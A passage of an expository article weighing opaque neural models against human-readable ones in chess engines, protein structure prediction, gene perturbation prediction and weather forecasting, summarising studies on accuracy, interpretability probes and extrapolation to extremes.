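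The 250-point gap is much less informative, because the developers stopped improving the formula in 2020 but kept improving the networks for the next three years. No one has measured how well a readable evaluation would do if people fitted it to the data now used to train the networks, or allowed it a more flexible form than a sum of 13 terms.

Even the 2020 result has another problem, because the early networks learned from the hand-written formula. The developers trained them on millions of positions that the older engine had evaluated by looking some moves ahead and then applying the formula. If White can win the queen in three moves, the formula alone might rate the position as level, but the formula combined with a search would rate it as winning. A network trained on the search-based ratings can learn to recognise such positions without a search, and so predict better than the formula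 alone. But it also inherits what people had put into the formula, much as networks for weather forecasting learn from data that physical models helped to make.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or a hand-written evaluation, and reliably beat the previous generation of engines. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same method. Its team supplied training data for Stockfish 14. For version 19, released in September 2026, Stockfish's developers used a Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions, so Stockfish's network now learns to predict scores from another opaque model.

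People still choose some of the chess concepts the network starts from, while training determines how it combines them. The developers of Stockfish 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. For Stockfish 19, they removed the threat inputs that proved redundant and added inputs that describe pairs of pawns.

For chess, there is good evidence that an opaque model predicts better than the best readable model anyone has built. It is less clear whether training took less work than people would have needed to find an equally good model. Stockfish's developers had worked on their program for 12 years, and the network overtook their formula in a single summer, but the first networks depended on scores that those 12 years of work had made possible. Losing 90 points would leave a program little hope of winning an engine championship, but an amateur checking their own games would hardly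 notice, since both versions could beat any human.

### Human concepts inside the networks

The choice between strength and readability would matter less if people could work out how the networks evaluate positions. Pálsson and Björnsson tried this with Stockfish's own network. They approximated its output with a weighted sum of familiar chess concepts, did the same for the formula, and compared how much each concept contributed. One difference was that the network could detect certain threats without any search. This helps explain why the network predicts better, but the weighted sum leaves out whatever the chosen concepts do not capture.

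Researchers have studied AlphaZero more. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts inside its network. They took many of these concepts from the hand-written evaluation of an older Stockfish and added 116 of their own, such as whether the player to move has both bishops. For each concept they fitted a probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network, with the weights chosen to match the concept's value as closely as possible. They fitted most probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. If a probe predicts king safety well from the tenth layer but poorly from the raw board, the network has computed something closely related to king safety by that layer.

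Many of the concepts were present in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. McGrath and his colleagues also fitted AlphaZero's predictions of the result to the difference between the two sides in the number of each kind of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those in beginners' books. Material began to affect the predictions first, and king safety and mobility did so later.

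Finding a concept in a network does not show that the network uses it. For example, probes could recover Stockfish's "imbalance" term, which covers things like having both bishops, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last of its main layers. The term also had almost no weight in predicting the result. In his thesis, *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, Pálsson (2024) found only a moderate correlation between how well probes detect a concept and how important it is.

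Human concepts also seem to account for less of what AlphaZero's network computes in its later layers. The probes typically stopped improving after about the tenth of its 20 main layers. McGrath and his colleagues also searched the later layers for recurring patterns without specifying any concepts, and most of what they found remained unexplained. The match with Stockfish's term for threats first improved and then declined as AlphaZero became stronger.

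Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without any search. Their probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, where guessing would score 50%. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. That may be right, but the last layers have to choose a move, so the network may instead be discarding concepts it has already used.

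This network is strong at standard chess but extrapolates poorly. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, its strength falls closer to an amateur's, though the rules and strategic ideas are largely the same. The probes also did worse there, with accuracy for knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) falling from about 84% to 72%. Other networks may not share this weakness, particularly those that work together with a search.

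Another difficulty is that networks trained in the same way can prefer different moves. McGrath and his colleagues compared four training runs of AlphaZero on a position from the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Two networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly favoured the alternative. Someone who carefully studied only one network might mistake an accident of its training run for a fact about chess.

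### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts and then tried to teach them to people. If both can be done well, that supports the suggestion that a finished model may be easier to understand than to discover.

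They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, one for each number in a layer of the network. When AlphaZero looks ahead, it produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Writing z⁺ and z⁻ for the layer's numbers at the same point in a preferred and a rejected line, the researchers looked for weights that satisfy

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, with as few weights as possible different from zero. Such a v measures something that the preferred plan has at least as much of throughout. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

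This produced many candidate concepts. To find those that could be taught, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions where the concept applied. They trained it on some of these positions and checked whether it improved on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because the patterns in grandmasters' games could account for them about as well as the patterns in AlphaZero's games.

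The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
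|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to attack a knight and provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakens the protection around Black's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

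All four players improved, but the evidence is weak. Schut and her colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2, and any whole-number changes that fit this pattern and average 0.85 have a standard error of at least 0.3. With that error, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles out of four. The study also had no comparison group that attempted the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions to the first. The players may just have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers raise this possibility, though they think it less likely with such experienced players. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

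It is also unclear what kind of understanding the grandmasters gained. They could sometimes find AlphaZero's move in a new position without repeating its calculations, which comes close to meeting de Regt and Dieks's criterion for understanding a theory. But the researchers could describe the concepts only roughly, and wrote that it was not immediately clear what the puzzles for a single concept had in common. The players learned something closer to a skill than to a term like mobility, which a programmer can define and add to a formula.

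## Protein structure and gene perturbation: two opposite results in biology

Chess programs can generate as much training data as their developers want by playing themselves, but biologists usually have to run an experiment to get each new example. Neural networks now predict the shapes of proteins far better than methods based on explicit physics. But large networks have often done no better than one-line formulas at predicting how a cell responds after someone alters one of its genes.

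### Searching for the lowest energy

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are called residues once they are in the chain. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Myoglobin, for example, can store oxygen in muscle because its shape includes a pocket for the iron-containing molecule that binds the oxygen. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains that measuring a shape in the laboratory is expensive because researchers usually have to crystallise the protein and study how X-rays scatter off it. Reading the order of the residues is much easier.

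In principle, a protein's sequence should be enough to predict its folded shape. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) recounts a 1961 experiment in which Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues showed that the sequence encodes the shape, with some important exceptions. The physical explanation is that the chain settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. So one way to predict the shape is to write down a formula for the energy, called a force field, and search for the shape that minimises it. According to *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science*, its terms include the lengths and angles of chemical bonds, the attraction between opposite charges, and the effect of the surrounding water, which drives oily residues into the protein's core. People can say what each term is for, so humans understand this model, even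 though it takes a computer to run it.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, give two reasons why the physical approach is difficult. First, the energy formula has to be accurate enough to single out the right shape but simple enough to calculate. Second, there are far too many shapes to try. If each of 100 residues could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so even someone with a perfect formula could fail to find the shape with the lowest energy.

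Researchers can avoid much of this search by using evidence from evolution. Suppose two residues touch in the folded protein, one with a positive charge and the other with a negative charge. If a mutation reverses the first charge, the protein may become unstable until a second mutation reverses the other. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together in related proteins from different species. A researcher who sees this pattern can guess, without calculating any energies, that the two residues are close to each other.

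### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that learned to use these traces. The system first searches databases of known sequences, one covering more than two billion, for relatives of the target protein. It lines them up so that each column contains the matching residue from every relative, an arrangement called a multiple sequence alignment. Where possible, it also finds a few related proteins whose shapes people have measured, to use as templates.

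The network then works on two tables. The first, the alignment, has a row for each relative and a column for each residue. The second has an entry for every pair of residues, which comes to hold information about how far apart they are. A stack of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, updates both tables in turn. When two columns of the alignment vary together, the entry for that pair of residues changes, and the pair entries also influence how the network combines information in the alignment.

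Some of the updates work on three residues at a time. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, A can't be more than 11 from C. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) The network therefore revises the entry for A and C using the entries for the other two sides of the triangle. This design doesn't force the distances to be consistent, but it makes it easy for training to produce updates that make them more consistent.

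The last part of the network converts the tables into a shape. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. The pieces don't have to stay connected as they move, which makes it easier to adjust one region without disturbing the rest. The system feeds the result back through the network several times. A conventional force field then corrects small violations of chemistry, but this doesn't make the prediction more accurate. The network also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

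Jumper and his colleagues trained a network on shapes released by April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. They then used it to predict shapes for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the predictions it rated as reliable, and trained a new network on these and the measured shapes. One training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised processors.

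### The result at CASP14

In CASP, a competition held every two years, entrants predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have measured but not yet made public. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best entrant. This measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of residues. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate on newer proteins, with a median error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 chains that were released after its training data and had no close match in it.

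AlphaFold 2's margin at CASP14 is weaker evidence about readable models than it seems, because other entrants also used neural networks. According to *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022), early entrants were inspired by the physics of folding, but methods based on known structures soon overtook them. The physics-based approach had therefore already fallen behind when AlphaFold arrived. Deep learning helped to raise the average score for proteins without a usable template from 52.9 out of 100 at CASP12 to 65.7 at CASP13, and AlphaFold 2 averaged 85.1 at CASP14.

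Roney and Ovchinnikov made a more direct comparison. For each of 133 proteins, they ranked thousands of candidate shapes of varying quality, using AlphaFold's confidence scores and the hand-designed energy formula of a program called Rosetta. The average correlation with the correct order was 0.925 for AlphaFold and 0.760 for Rosetta, where 1 means exactly the right order. The difference was smaller for the methods' top choices, which had average TM-scores of 0.933 for AlphaFold and 0.901 for Rosetta. The TM-score measures similarity to the true shape: 1 is a perfect match, and anything above 0.5 usually means the same overall fold.

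The 11 days of training exclude the work of producing the data, so they make the comparison with science look more one-sided than it is. Experimenters had by then determined about 100,000 unique protein structures, each of which could take months or years. A physicist's formula would also need data to set its constants, but probably far less.

### Successors

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that a collaboration including Google DeepMind has added almost two million high-confidence predictions of protein complexes to the public AlphaFold database. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub (2026) released an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures and ESMFold2, which draws on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein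 sequences. Its researchers used ESMFold2 to design new proteins for five targets in cancer and immunology, and laboratory tests confirmed that the designs bound tightly.

At CASP17 in late 2026, a Chinese team took first place in several categories, including single proteins, with a system called EnsembleFold. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that it runs several prediction programs in parallel and chooses among the structures they produce. Understanding its answers would probably require explaining several opaque models.

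### What people understand of it

People understand AlphaFold 2's design well, and it draws on a good deal of biology and geometry. Jumper and his colleagues chose the alignments, the triangles and the rigid pieces, and designed the network so that rotating the whole protein would not change the answer. They credit these choices with helping the network learn from limited data. But they did not build in, for example, a way to score hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that hold much of a protein together, and the network still places them well.

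To see how a prediction develops, AlphaFold 2's developers trained a separate output stage for each of the network's 48 blocks. For one protein, the network had the right shape within the first few blocks. For a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the pieces through almost all 48. These intermediate predictions show when the network arrives at a structure, but not why it arrives at that one.

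Roney and Ovchinnikov suggest a reason, based on a test in which AlphaFold ranked candidate shapes for a protein. They gave it no related sequences, only the target's own sequence and a candidate shape disguised as a template, and it could still tell good candidates from bad ones. From the sequence alone, its predictions were poor, with an average TM-score of 0.408. They conclude that training produced something like an energy function, meaning a score that is best near the true shape but needn't match the physical energy, and that the network needs related sequences mainly to find the right region to search. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* also reports evidence of a learned energy function, but says it is unlikely to resemble the natural one except near the minima.

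Even if AlphaFold has learned which shapes are stable, it may not have learned how a protein reaches them. Outeiral and his colleagues tested this on 170 proteins, some of which fold in a single step and others through intermediate stages. They tried to tell the two groups apart using the sequence of shapes that each prediction program produces as it runs. With AlphaFold 2's shapes, they classified about 61% of the proteins correctly, while a rule that used only chain length reached about 66%. AlphaFold's training rewarded it only for the final shape, so this is not very surprising.

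More recent studies have intervened inside the networks. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, examined three of them, including OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2. They took the internal numbers for a hairpin, where the chain doubles back on itself, and inserted them into the calculation for a protein that would normally form a helix there. When they replaced the numbers throughout the network, or made the reverse swap, the new motif appeared in about 40% of cases. They also found a direction in the numbers that corresponds to electric charge. Giving two neighbouring stretches opposite charges made hairpins form, and giving both sides of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 Å apart, as physics would predict. This is better evidence than the chess probes gave, because it shows that the network uses the concept, but it covers only two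 of the simplest motifs.

Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, examined whether the triangle updates do what their designers intended. They estimated distances from OpenFold's pair entries after each block and counted how often three distances could not form a triangle. These violations fell, rose, then fell again. But when they randomly shuffled the errors among similar distances, the pattern looked much the same, so they leave open whether the network is correcting its geometry where violations fell.

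### Where it fails

In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) removed related sequences from AlphaFold 3's input for 400 proteins, and its average TM-score fell from 0.94 to 0.54. If AlphaFold worked mainly from physics, the drop should have been limited. With ten related sequences chosen at random, accuracy came close to its normal level, but ten that were nearly identical to the target hardly helped, and sequences from unrelated proteins didn't help at all. Feldman and Skolnick infer that AlphaFold 3 works much like an advanced system for recognising known folds.

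In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) damaged 200 protein sequences, for example by replacing small oily residues with large water-loving ones. Such changes should often make a real protein lose its structure. With 40% of the residues replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins on average. Its predictions also changed little for 15 proteins known to switch between folds, even when the researchers targeted the regions responsible for the switch.

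Part of this insensitivity is reasonable, since natural proteins with very different sequences can share a fold. The test is still good evidence that the network extrapolates poorly to sequences that evolution would not have kept. It doesn't show that a physical model would have predicted the damaged proteins better, because the researchers compared each new prediction with AlphaFold's original one and did not make the proteins in a laboratory. ESMFold, an earlier relative of ESMFold2 that does not use alignments, changed its predictions much more, but nobody knows whether the changes were right.

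In five years of study, researchers have identified some of the concepts inside these networks and, in a few cases, shown how they affect the predicted structure. Nobody can yet trace how a network gets from a sequence to a particular shape. The two main explanations, that the networks have learned an energy function and that they recognize known folds, may both be partly true.

### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

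When a gene is active, a cell makes RNA copies of it, and researchers can count these copies in each of thousands of cells. They can also use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to turn a chosen gene up or down, which biologists call a perturbation, and see how the activity of other genes changes. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million possible pairs, so no laboratory can test every pair. A model that predicted the effects of perturbing the untested pairs would help biologists choose which experiments to do next.

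Several groups have built neural networks for this. One is GEARS, which uses existing knowledge about how genes are related. Others are foundation models, which are trained on the gene activity of millions of cells and then adapted to a particular task. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced GEARS, reported that it outperformed the alternatives, but these were fairly easy to beat, and one of them simply predicted that altering a gene would have no effect.

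In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared simple baselines with stronger models: GEARS, another network called CPA, and five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE). The last three were not designed for the task, so the researchers added a linear step to turn their outputs into predictions.

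Their first test used a dataset in which experimenters had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simple opponent added up the two separate effects:

prediction for A and B together = activity with A altered + activity with B altered − activity with neither altered.

Activity is measured on a logarithmic scale. If a gene normally measures 3, rises to 4 when A is altered and to 3.5 when B is altered, its predicted activity when both are altered is 4.5. The researchers measured error as the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and observed activity, over the 1,000 most active genes. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the sum, which used no data on pairs.

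The sum can never predict that two genes interact. Measured activity differed clearly from the sum in about 5,000 of the 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. None of the networks identified these interactions better than a rule that always predicted the activity of unaltered cells. The networks were especially poor at finding cases where two changes together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

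The second test was on single genes that the models had not seen altered, using three datasets from two kinds of cell, K562 and RPE1. One opponent predicted the average over all the alterations in the training data, whichever gene was involved. The other was a linear model,

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b,

where Y is the table of measured activity, b is the average for each measured gene, G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, P describes each altered gene with ten more, and W is a table of 100 weights that connects them. None of the networks consistently did better than either opponent. The most accurate predictions came from the linear model when P came from a separate perturbation dataset, which for two of the three tests covered the other kind of cell.

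Ahlmann-Eltze and his colleagues asked the networks' developers to check their code, which makes it less likely that they used the models badly. Other researchers reached similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, found a simple method that outperformed the best networks, and *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten datasets.

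The winning formulas are readable in different senses. Anyone can follow the sum of two effects. The linear model is short, but its ten numbers per gene come from a statistical procedure and may not represent anything a biologist would recognise. The overall average is the easiest to understand, but it doesn't show how one gene differs from another.

### Whether the metrics were fair

The main objection to these comparisons rests on this last point. Most alterations have a large effect in common, perhaps because cells respond to stress in similar ways, and a model can score well by predicting only that effect. Suppose, for example, that altering a gene changes 10 out of 1,000 genes by one unit each, beyond the common response. The average misses all ten changes, for a total squared error of 10. A second model is off by only 0.2 on each of those ten genes, but it is also off by 0.1 on each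 of the other 990. Its total squared error is 0.4 + 9.9 = 10.3, so it scores worse than the average even though it found every affected gene.

*Diversity by Design* (2025) makes this argument with simulated and real data. It also finds that differences between the unaltered cells and the rest can bias the scores. It proposes giving more weight to the genes that respond to each alteration, and comparing every score with those of the average and of a repeat of the experiment. With this scoring, the average drops to the bottom of the ranking and models that capture specific effects move up.

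The objection is strong for single genes, but it doesn't explain the result for pairs very well. The sum of two effects differs from pair to pair, so its success doesn't come from always making the same prediction. Ahlmann-Eltze and his colleagues also tried other measures, including errors on only the most strongly affected genes, and got the same overall result for pairs.

Results from 2026 are more encouraging for learned models, though not especially for deep ones. In *AmbiModBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model correctly predicts whether each of the 100 most strongly affected genes will go up or down. Kernel ridge regression, a fairly simple method, beat the average by 2.31 percentage points on RPE1 cells (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.18) but did no better than the average on K562 cells. They also showed that shuffling the predictions among the genes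 leaves the score on some popular metrics unchanged, so a good score on those metrics does not show that a model has identified the right genes.

*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on six datasets and found another problem. Many models predict a single profile for each alteration, and the usual software copies it once per cell before running a statistical test. The test treats the copies as independent evidence, so tiny predicted effects look significant. For one metric, changing how many genes counted towards the score changed the winner in 86.7% of comparisons. With this taken into account, the best method overall was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its descriptions of genes came from the Gene Ontology, a database of what biologists know about genes.

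This winner, a random forest, doesn't fully support either side of the argument about readability. It takes little compute and uses facts that people wrote down, but nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once. The runner-up was another random forest that took its descriptions of genes from scFoundation, so pretraining a large network does seem to produce something useful, even when the network itself predicts poorly.

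Deep models also have difficulty predicting the effects of gene alterations in a new kind of cell. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) introduces a network and tests it on K562 cells after training on three other kinds. Averaging the effect of the same alteration in the other cells gave the best correlation, and a linear model came second. The new network was the best of the deep models. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that it is still unclear how useful foundation models are for this task.

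### Why the two problems might differ

The most obvious difference is the amount of data. AlphaFold 2 could learn from about 100,000 unique proteins, and a protein of 300 residues supplies distances between 44,850 pairs of residues. The six datasets that Panagopoulos and his colleagues used contain between 86 and 2,393 alterations each. Some include around 300,000 cells, but cells with the same alteration are mostly repeated measurements of one example.

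More data of the right kind helps with both problems. IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد* reports that drug companies trained OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 of their private structures and got a much better model than public data allows. For gene perturbation, the gain that Huang and her colleagues found on RPE1 cells grew as they added training examples. They argue that the gain depends on whether the training set includes genes similar to the one being predicted, but adding examples usually adds similar genes too, so their experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of similarity from the effect of size. Ahlmann-Eltze and his colleagues found that pretraining on other perturbation experiments improved predictions, while pretraining on millions of ordinary cells made little difference. It is still a conjecture that deep networks would predict best if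 they were trained on 100,000 alterations.

The measurements also differ in quality. Experimenters can often locate a protein's atoms to within a fraction of an atom's width, while the measured effect of altering a gene may be an average over a few dozen cells. In one of the six datasets, the median was 45. Averages over so few cells are noisy, and noise often favours simple models. *OCCAM* (2026) shows how to measure this noise by splitting the cells for each alteration in half and checking how well the two halves agree. Noise is a plausible explanation for the opposite results, but none of these studies reduced it while holding everything else fixed to see whether the networks would then predict better than the simple models.

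The evidence is best for evolutionary information, at least for proteins, because accuracy collapsed when Feldman and Skolnick removed it. Related sequences are in effect the results of an enormous natural experiment on which changes a protein can tolerate. Biologists have no comparable record of how thousands of genes in a given kind of cell respond when one of them changes. This probably contributes to the difference, but the AlphaFold experiment can't show that a similar record would make the perturbation models accurate.

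The designers of protein-structure networks also had exact geometry. In any protein, the distances between any three amino acids must form a triangle, and Jumper and his colleagues could build their network around that fact. No one has found a rule as precise and general for how genes affect one another, so perturbation networks have had to learn far more from far fewer examples.

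## Weather forecasting: better on average, worse on records

Weather forecasters have exact laws and a great deal of data, both of which the gene-perturbation networks lacked. They also have an unusually strong model that humans understand. For more than half a century, forecasting centres have predicted the weather by solving the equations of atmospheric motion. Better observations, models and computers have extended useful forecasts by roughly a day per decade, according to Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. Since 2022, neural networks have outperformed these physical models on most measures of average performance. Researchers still disagree about how well the networks predict weather more extreme than anything in their training data.

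### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called an analysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physical model many researchers consider the best in the world, makes its analysis by combining measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast from the model itself (*From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The analysis gives values for temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a three-dimensional grid. The model then calculates how each value will change over the next few minutes, updates the grid, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast.

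Part of the calculation deals with wind carrying warm or cold air from place to place. Over a short time Δt, this changes the temperature at a fixed point by about

ΔT = −u × s × Δt,

where u is the wind speed and s is how fast the temperature rises in the direction the wind is blowing. Suppose a west wind blows at 10 metres per second, and the air gets 1°C colder for every 100 km to the west. In ten minutes the air moves 6 km, so the temperature at the fixed point falls by 0.06°C. Other terms cover sunlight, condensation, pressure and the Earth's rotation. Some processes, such as thunderstorms, are too small for the grid, and modellers estimate their average effect with approximate formulas called parametrisations.

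ECMWF's physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), does this on a grid with points about 9 km apart and 137 vertical levels. No one could work through a forecast by hand, but meteorologists can say what each term is for and change one to see what happens. Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so ECMWF also runs the model about 50 times from slightly different starting states. The spread of this ensemble indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

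A learned model replaces the equations with a single trained function. ECMWF's version is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). As Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) explain in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, it takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now:

x(t + 6) = f(x(t), x(t − 6)).

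To forecast further ahead, the system treats its own prediction as the new present and repeats the six-hour step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. At each step, the network first condenses the weather onto a coarser grid of 40,320 points. Sixteen layers then pass information between these points, and a final stage converts the result back to the full grid. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, also moves forward in six-hour steps.

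The developers first trained AIFS on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, with data from 1979 to 2022. Training updated the model's weights 260,000 times to reduce a weighted squared error in its six-hour predictions. The developers then trained it on chains of its own predictions, starting with one step and working up to twelve, so that its own errors would degrade later steps less. Training took about three days on a supercomputer, and the model makes a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on a single processor. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that AIFS produces forecasts ten times faster than the physical model and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

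### Average accuracy

GraphCast was more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, from ECMWF itself, reports that AIFS has errors 5 to 15% lower than the IFS's for most variables, in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. For rain, AIFS gives up to a day of extra warning. It is also much better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones, but tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid points are about 31 km apart, which makes it hard to represent a cyclone's small, violent core.

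ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026. The IFS gained a better treatment of heavy local rain and a new model of the ocean and sea ice (ECMWF, 2026). The new version of AIFS, AIFS v2, also forecasts waves and snow cover. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that its errors in wave height are around 10% lower than those of the upgraded IFS.

This is strong evidence that an opaque model can predict best, because the physical model reflects decades of well-funded work. It also gives some idea of what is lost by insisting on a model people can understand. A centre that used only the physical model would have somewhat larger average errors and a much higher energy bill, but its forecasts would still be very useful.

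The ranking can change when researchers check forecasts against instruments on the ground. Kocsis and Baran compared ensemble forecasts of wind speed from the two ECMWF systems with measurements at 9,246 weather stations between September and November 2025. The physical model did better at every lead time up to 15 days. AIFS was about 4% worse on a standard score for ensembles and about 3% worse on the average error of its median forecast. AIFS's coarser grid may be part of the reason, since wind at a station can depend on a nearby hill or coast. The study covers less than three months and an earlier version of AIFS. AIFS's developers had found the opposite for wind in the tropics and most of the northern hemisphere, over a longer period and at different stations.

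Kocsis and Baran then corrected both sets of forecasts with a short statistical formula. For each station and lead time, it turns the average f and variance S² of the 50 forecasts into a new centre μ and variance σ²:

μ = a + b²f and σ² = c² + d²S².

The four constants come from the forecasts and measurements of the previous 60 days. At a station in a sheltered valley, for example, they lower the predicted wind. After this correction, the physical model was still significantly better for the first four days, but from day 5 to day 14 the difference was not significant. So most of the original gap came from systematic errors that a readable formula could remove.

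### The test on record-breaking weather

A model can have a low average error and still forecast rare events badly, because they contribute so little to the average. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models on weather that broke local records.

They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, the period that most of the networks had trained on. Anything beyond these values in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. For example, if a cell's hottest August value was 41°C, then 41.5°C in August 2020 was a record, with a margin of half a degree. Because each month had its own limits, an unusually warm January day could be a record too.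 In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, because a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells on several days.

The networks were GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and FuXi, a model from a team in Shanghai. Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three networks predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in forecasts only a few days ahead. Zhang and his colleagues found the same pattern in the weather of 2018 and when they tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for daily use.

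The networks forecast too few records and usually underestimated how extreme the records were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value for each place in their training data. This tendency was much weaker in HRES for heat and wind, and almost absent for cold. Zhang and his colleagues conclude that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation. The equations in HRES apply to air at 42°C just as they do at 41°C, whatever the previous record was.

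A forecaster who predicted a record every day would do very well on a test that includes only days when a record fell, because the test ignores the days when the prediction was wrong. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

Zhang and his colleagues checked for this bias in two main ways. First, they raised and lowered each model's forecasts to see how many false alarms it produced for a given share of records caught. Whatever that share was, HRES produced fewer than GraphCast. Second, they looked only at cases in which HRES and GraphCast had both forecast a record, instead of cases in which a record occurred. HRES still had smaller errors, though there were far fewer cases.

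### Single forecasts and averages

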